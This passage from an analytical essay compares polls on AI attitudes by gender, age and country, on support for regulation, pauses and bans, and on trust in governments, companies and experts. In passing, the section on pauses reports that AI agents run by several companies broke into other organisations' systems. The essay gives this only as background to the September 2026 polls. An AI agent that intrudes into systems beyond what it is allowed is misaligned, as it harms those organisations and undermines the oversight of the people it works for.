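Men also use AI more. English and colleagues report that 41 per cent of men and 33 per cent of women in the United States use it weekly for personal purposes, compared with 32 and 21 per cent in France. But this can explain very little of the gender gap in opinion. In Gallup's international survey, Americans who used AI every day were 12 points less likely to be worried than those who used it less often. Even if use caused that entire difference, the 8-point gap in use between American men and women would produce a gap in worry of only about 1 point.

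A broader explanation is that women tend to be more cautious about new technology. By the 1990s, psychologists had found that women rated many hazards, including nuclear power, as riskier than men did. Work may also matter, because women hold most secretarial and clerical jobs, which consist largely of tasks that AI can do. This would help explain why the gap is wider on the economy.

The gender gap can explain little of the difference between countries, because women are about half the population everywhere. If men in two countries held identical views, but women were 14 points more negative than men in one and 7 points more negative in the other, the national totals would differ by only 3.5 points.

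### Young and old

Young Americans used to be much less worried about AI than older ones. McClain and Park give the percentage in each age group who were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |
| Difference | 12 | 16 | 19 | 20 | 9 | 4 |

Over the same period, the share of under-30s who were more excited than concerned fell from 25 to 11 per cent.

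In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, Greeks and Americans were about equally concerned about AI overall. But older Greeks were still far more concerned than young Greeks, a pattern that looked more like the American one from a year or two earlier.

Young Americans are now the most negative age group on questions about harm from AI. In 2026, Gallup found that 47 per cent of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 27 per cent in 2024 and above the national figure of 39 per cent. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47 per cent of under-30s expected AI's effect on the country to be negative, compared with 30 per cent of people aged 65 and over.

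In Public First's surveys, the net score for AI's effect on society among Americans aged 18 to 24 fell from +4 in 2025 to −13 in 2026. Dahlkamp reports a similar shift among young Britons. In 2025, YouGov found that under-30s in continental Europe were less worried about their future careers than those in English-speaking countries, but that poll is too early to show whether they have since become more negative.

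In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Many of them are probably mistaken, since Goldman Sachs's count of layoffs implies that fewer than 2 per cent of adults would know someone who had. Dessewffy's argument about layoffs is therefore stronger if it concerns what people believe about AI and jobs as well as actual losses.

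But fear for their own jobs does not explain why the youngest adults are the most negative. In Annenberg's spring survey, 29 per cent of under-30s were worried about losing work to AI, compared with 44 per cent of people aged 30 to 49. The young and the old differed most on the environment, which 67 per cent of under-30s expected AI to harm, compared with 35 per cent of people aged 65 and over. A belief that AI is unreliable does not seem to explain young people's dislike of it either, since they were more likely than older Americans to trust it in a February poll by YouGov (2026).

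The under-30s are about a fifth of American adults, so they have a limited effect on national figures. Their 11-point rise in Gallup's survey between 2025 and 2026 accounts for about 2 points of the 8-point national rise. In Annenberg's summer survey, the national figure would have been about 3 points lower if the under-30s had been no more negative than the over-65s.

That effect cannot simply be added to the effect of voting for the left, because young Americans and women both lean towards the Democrats. A young woman who votes Democratic belongs to all three of the more negative groups. To separate these effects, a pollster would have to compare people who differ in only one respect, such as younger and older progressives. If Mandate interviewed about 1,556 Americans, only about 125 would be progressives under 30, and the margin of error for that group would be nearly 9 points.

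## What people want governments to do

Dessewffy concludes from the Mandate survey that people want AI regulated, not banned. He writes in Social Europe that a total ban would lose to everyday experience within one election cycle. In his view, Americans and Britons want to restrain a technology they already consider harmful, while continental Europeans want guardrails around one they have not yet judged. He advises the European left to embrace the technology, protect workers and write the rules, so that it does not become associated with fear of AI while the right becomes associated with the future.

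His article doesn't say what percentage of people want rules or oppose a ban. Other pollsters have asked about both, though much more often in the United States than in Europe.

### Support for regulation in the United States

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that in February and March 2026, 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26 per cent about the right amount and 8 per cent too much. A Rutgers survey that ended on 1 August found that 59 per cent wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25 per cent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

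The two surveys found different gaps between the parties. In the Annenberg survey, 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little, a gap of 24 points. In the Rutgers survey, 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans wanted strict rules, a gap of 5 points. The wording may explain the difference. Rutgers asked what the rules should be, while Annenberg asked about the government's record, and Republicans may hesitate to fault a government led by their own party.

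Other results suggest that Democrats and Republicans share some goals. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC (AP-NORC). About eight in ten adults thought the government should give high priority to protecting workers and to keeping AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. The parties differed more on limiting environmental harm and on competing with other countries.

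Some questions make caution easy to choose, since few people are against being careful. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China. The question would be a harder test if it included a drawback of caution that respondents might notice, such as higher prices or a longer wait for a new medical treatment.

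### Whether people who see more harm want more rules

In the United States, people who expected more harm from AI were more likely to say that the government had done too little. Among those who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative, 83 per cent told Annenberg this, compared with 57 per cent of those who expected equal good and harm and 43 per cent of those who expected a very positive impact. Even in that last, small group, many people wanted more regulation of AI.

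These figures also show that a difference in perceived harm would change the national demand for rules only slightly. If 83 per cent of all the people who expected a negative impact (42 per cent of the sample) wanted more regulation, then the national figure of 65 per cent implies that about 52 per cent of everyone else did too, a difference of 31 points. If 15 per cent of the public moved from one group to the other, matching Mandate's gap between Americans and continental Europeans, the national figure would change by less than 5 points.

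YouGov's international surveys allow a comparison between countries. English and colleagues asked whether it was more important for governments to put effective regulations in place, even if this slowed AI down, or for the technology to develop freely, even with less regulation. They give figures for six countries, which the table sets beside the net scores for AI's effect on society:

| Country | Effect on society (net score) | Regulation (%) | Free development (%) | Neither (%) | Regulation, of those taking a side (%) |
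|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | −23 | 78 | 8 | 14 | 91 |
| Australia | −10 | 76 | 10 | 14 | 88 |
| Spain | +20 | 73 | 16 | 11 | 82 |
| United States | −23 | 71 | 14 | 15 | 84 |
| Germany | −5 | 59 | 19 | 22 | 76 |
| Romania | +17 | 55 | 20 | 25 | 73 |

Across the six countries, support for regulation tended to be higher where people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively. The correlation is about 0.5, but six countries are too few to show that the link is real. Spain is an exception, because Spaniards were the most positive about AI's effect yet wanted regulation about as much as Americans did. Germans were much less positive than Spaniards but wanted regulation less.

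Germany and Romania had the lowest support for regulation of the 11 countries surveyed, and Britain had the highest. Support in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland must therefore be between 59 and 78 per cent, so the average for the seven continental countries is between 60 and 71 per cent. Americans, at 71 per cent, were level with that average or up to 11 points above it. Support may well be higher in the English-speaking countries, but majorities in both groups want regulation.

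In a spring 2024 survey of 11 countries, support for an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI was also highest in Britain, at more than 80 per cent, and lowest in Italy and South Korea, at about 60 per cent (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026, *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*). Britons may simply be used to the idea, since independent regulators already oversee their broadcasting, energy and water.

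Polling across the European Union fits Dessewffy's description fairly well. Lahiri (2026), in *AI has failed to win people's trust*, cites a survey by the research company Verian for the European Commission. It found that 84 per cent of Europeans agreed that AI and robots need careful management, 62 per cent viewed AI at work favourably, and 66 per cent thought it would destroy more jobs than it created. Many people must therefore have held all three views. But "careful management" is vague, and someone could agree with it without wanting any new laws. Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues (2025), in *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?*, asked about policy more directly and found no public demand for deregulation in six countries.

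These polls can't distinguish Dessewffy's "restraint" from his "guardrails", because people who want to hold AI back and people who want to use it safely would both choose regulation. Sacchi and Buzzelli come closer by describing different effects on employment to respondents. Support for strict regulation of AI at work was highest when firms cut jobs without increasing their profits, and it fell sharply when new jobs appeared alongside the losses. Many people's preferred strictness therefore depends on how AI affects workers, which supports Dessewffy's advice to the left to protect them. Left-leaning respondents wanted stricter rules overall, but the employment scenario changed opinions across the political spectrum, and radical-right voters were as sensitive to it as anyone.

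### Pauses and bans

Dessewffy is probably right that few people want to ban AI altogether. In the United States, Morning Consult found that 21 per cent thought AI should be avoided entirely, while 29 per cent wanted to limit it to certain tasks. Some people who think a technology should be avoided would still not make it illegal.

Two polls from September 2026 let Americans choose between stopping AI development and slowing it down. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, gives the results in percentages:

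| What AI companies should do | CBS News and YouGov, 16–18 September | Quinnipiac, 24–27 September |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 12 | 30 |
| Slow down | 43 | 47 |
| Keep the current pace | 37 | 14 |
| Speed up | 7 | 5 |
| Don't know or no answer | – | 4 |

In both polls, more people wanted to slow down than to stop, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* made that its headline. But the share who wanted to stop was 18 points higher in Quinnipiac's poll, a difference too large to be chance. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems" and described the stop or slowdown as lasting until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News asked about AI research and development in general and set no condition for resuming. People can more easily support a temporary halt for safety checks than an indefinite one.

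The polls also followed a few months in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. But concern about speed predated these events. Hendrix notes that 59 per cent of voters told Fox News in January that the use of AI was moving too quickly.

When pollsters present a pause or a ban on its own, without slowing down as an alternative, most Americans support it:

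- The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on its development until safety was proven.
- Sixty-eight per cent of voters backed a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026).
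- Over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, as Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports.

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found an even larger majority. Eighty-two per cent of 1,007 likely voters agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they could show that it can be controlled. The survey asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, a format that tends to inflate support. The result still complicates a simple contrast between rules and bans, because this requirement is a rule that would also act as a ban for any company that couldn't meet it.

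Many Americans would also ban particular uses of AI. In a Rutgers survey, between 45 and 54 per cent, depending on the decision, said AI should play no part in hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Some towns have already voted to ban data centres.

Evidence from continental Europe is scarce, and the clearest example goes against Dessewffy. *Egy friss felmérés szerint a magyarok valós veszélynek tartják* (Molnár, 2026) describes a poll by the Hungarian research centre 21 Kutatóközpont, published in October. The poll found that a majority of Hungarians would support halting AI development. Fifty-eight per cent thought advanced AI could lead to human extinction or other serious harm, and 79 per cent feared a catastrophe if it fell into the wrong hands.

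Hungary is one of the countries where Mandate found the most people undecided about AI's merits. People who are unsure whether AI is good on the whole do not necessarily prefer guardrails to a halt, because they may want work on it to stop until the dangers are clearer. Americans chose slowing down, and Hungarians might well have done the same if the pollster had offered it. Until pollsters ask the same question in several European countries, Dessewffy's "rules, not bans" is closer to a guess about European opinion than a finding.

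### Whom people trust to write the rules

Many of the Americans who want regulation doubt that their government can provide it. In January 2026, Fox News found that 63 per cent of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, about the same share as in 2023. In a CBS News poll, about two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure AI was used appropriately. If 65 per cent of the public think the government has done too little and 63 per cent doubt its ability to regulate AI, at least 28 per cent must hold both views.

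In 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55 per cent trusted their own country, 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China. Americans were split on their own country, with 44 per cent trusting it to regulate AI and 47 per cent not trusting it. In India, 89 per cent trusted their own country, compared with 22 per cent in Greece.

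The preference for the EU over the United States may reflect opinions of the two powers as much as knowledge of their AI policies. The same problem affects a YouGov question about enforcing rules on large technology companies even at the risk of annoying Donald Trump. English and colleagues found support for enforcement at 75 per cent in Britain, 68 in the Netherlands, 64 in Germany, 53 in both France and Italy, and 43 in Romania. They note that Trump's unpopularity probably raised these figures.

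People trust AI companies less than they trust governments. Lahiri reports a CNBC and Generation Lab poll of 1,088 people, most of whom did not trust any of nine AI industry leaders to act responsibly. Distrust ranged from 65 per cent for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81 per cent for Alex Karp of Palantir. Generation Lab specialises in polling young adults, so older people may distrust them less.

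Distrust of both governments and companies would help explain the appeal of outside experts. In 2025 Gallup found that majorities favoured independent expert testing as well as government regulation. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that a vast majority would require companies to meet independent safety benchmarks. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, respondents put international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ahead of the companies. But only 36 per cent in the CNBC poll thought an independent expert body should set the rules. People may want experts to test AI systems but elected politicians to decide what counts as safe enough.

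Neither American party has won much trust on AI. Labow reports that 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle it and 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, while 39 per cent trusted neither. Among Democrats, 76 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans, but the Democratic Party had gained almost no advantage from sharing the wider public's worry. This gives some support to Dessewffy's warning that the left cannot build a coalition on fear of AI. But it does not suggest that fear loses the left votes, since Republicans did no better and only 31 per cent of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI.

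### Whether existing rules reassure Europeans

Continental Europeans might see less harm in AI because the law already protects them from some of it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and sets requirements for others according to their risk. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, although some states have passed their own laws.

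Dessewffy writes that institutions have yet to turn the public's demand for regulation into policy, but he never mentions the EU's AI Act. His description fits the United States better than the EU, though he has a point that enforcing rules is harder than writing them. *A mesterséges intelligencia rendelet végrehajtása*, a September 2025 briefing for the Hungarian parliament by Képviselői Információs Szolgálat, was still explaining which national authorities each member state had to name to carry out the Act.

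The timing counts against the idea that the Act made Europeans calmer. The gap in nervousness that Ipsos measured was as wide in late 2021, more than two years before the EU adopted the law, as in 2025. Other evidence counts against an effect from earlier European laws, such as the data-protection regulation that took effect in 2018. Britain applied that regulation as an EU member and has kept most of it, yet Britons were nearly as nervous as Americans in 2021. The Irish live under both the regulation and the Act and are no calmer than Americans.

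Existing rules could still reduce the demand for new ones without changing how people feel about AI. That might explain why Germans and Romanians were the least likely to choose regulation in YouGov's survey, while support was higher in Britain, Australia and the United States, none of which has a law like the AI Act. Spain does not fit this explanation, because Spaniards live under the same Act as Germans but were 14 points more likely to choose regulation.

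People's concern about AI may depend more on their trust in the regulator than on the rules themselves. In Pew's 2025 survey, Greeks had the least trust in their country to regulate AI and were among the most concerned about AI, while 72 per cent of Israelis trusted theirs and few were mainly concerned. The Japanese are again an exception, with little trust but also little nervousness in the Ipsos survey.

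A pollster could test the explanation directly by describing the AI Act to a random half of respondents in France or Germany, then asking everyone whether AI is harming society. If existing rules reassure people, the half told about the Act should report less harm. A small difference would be harder to interpret, because some people in the other half would already know about the Act.
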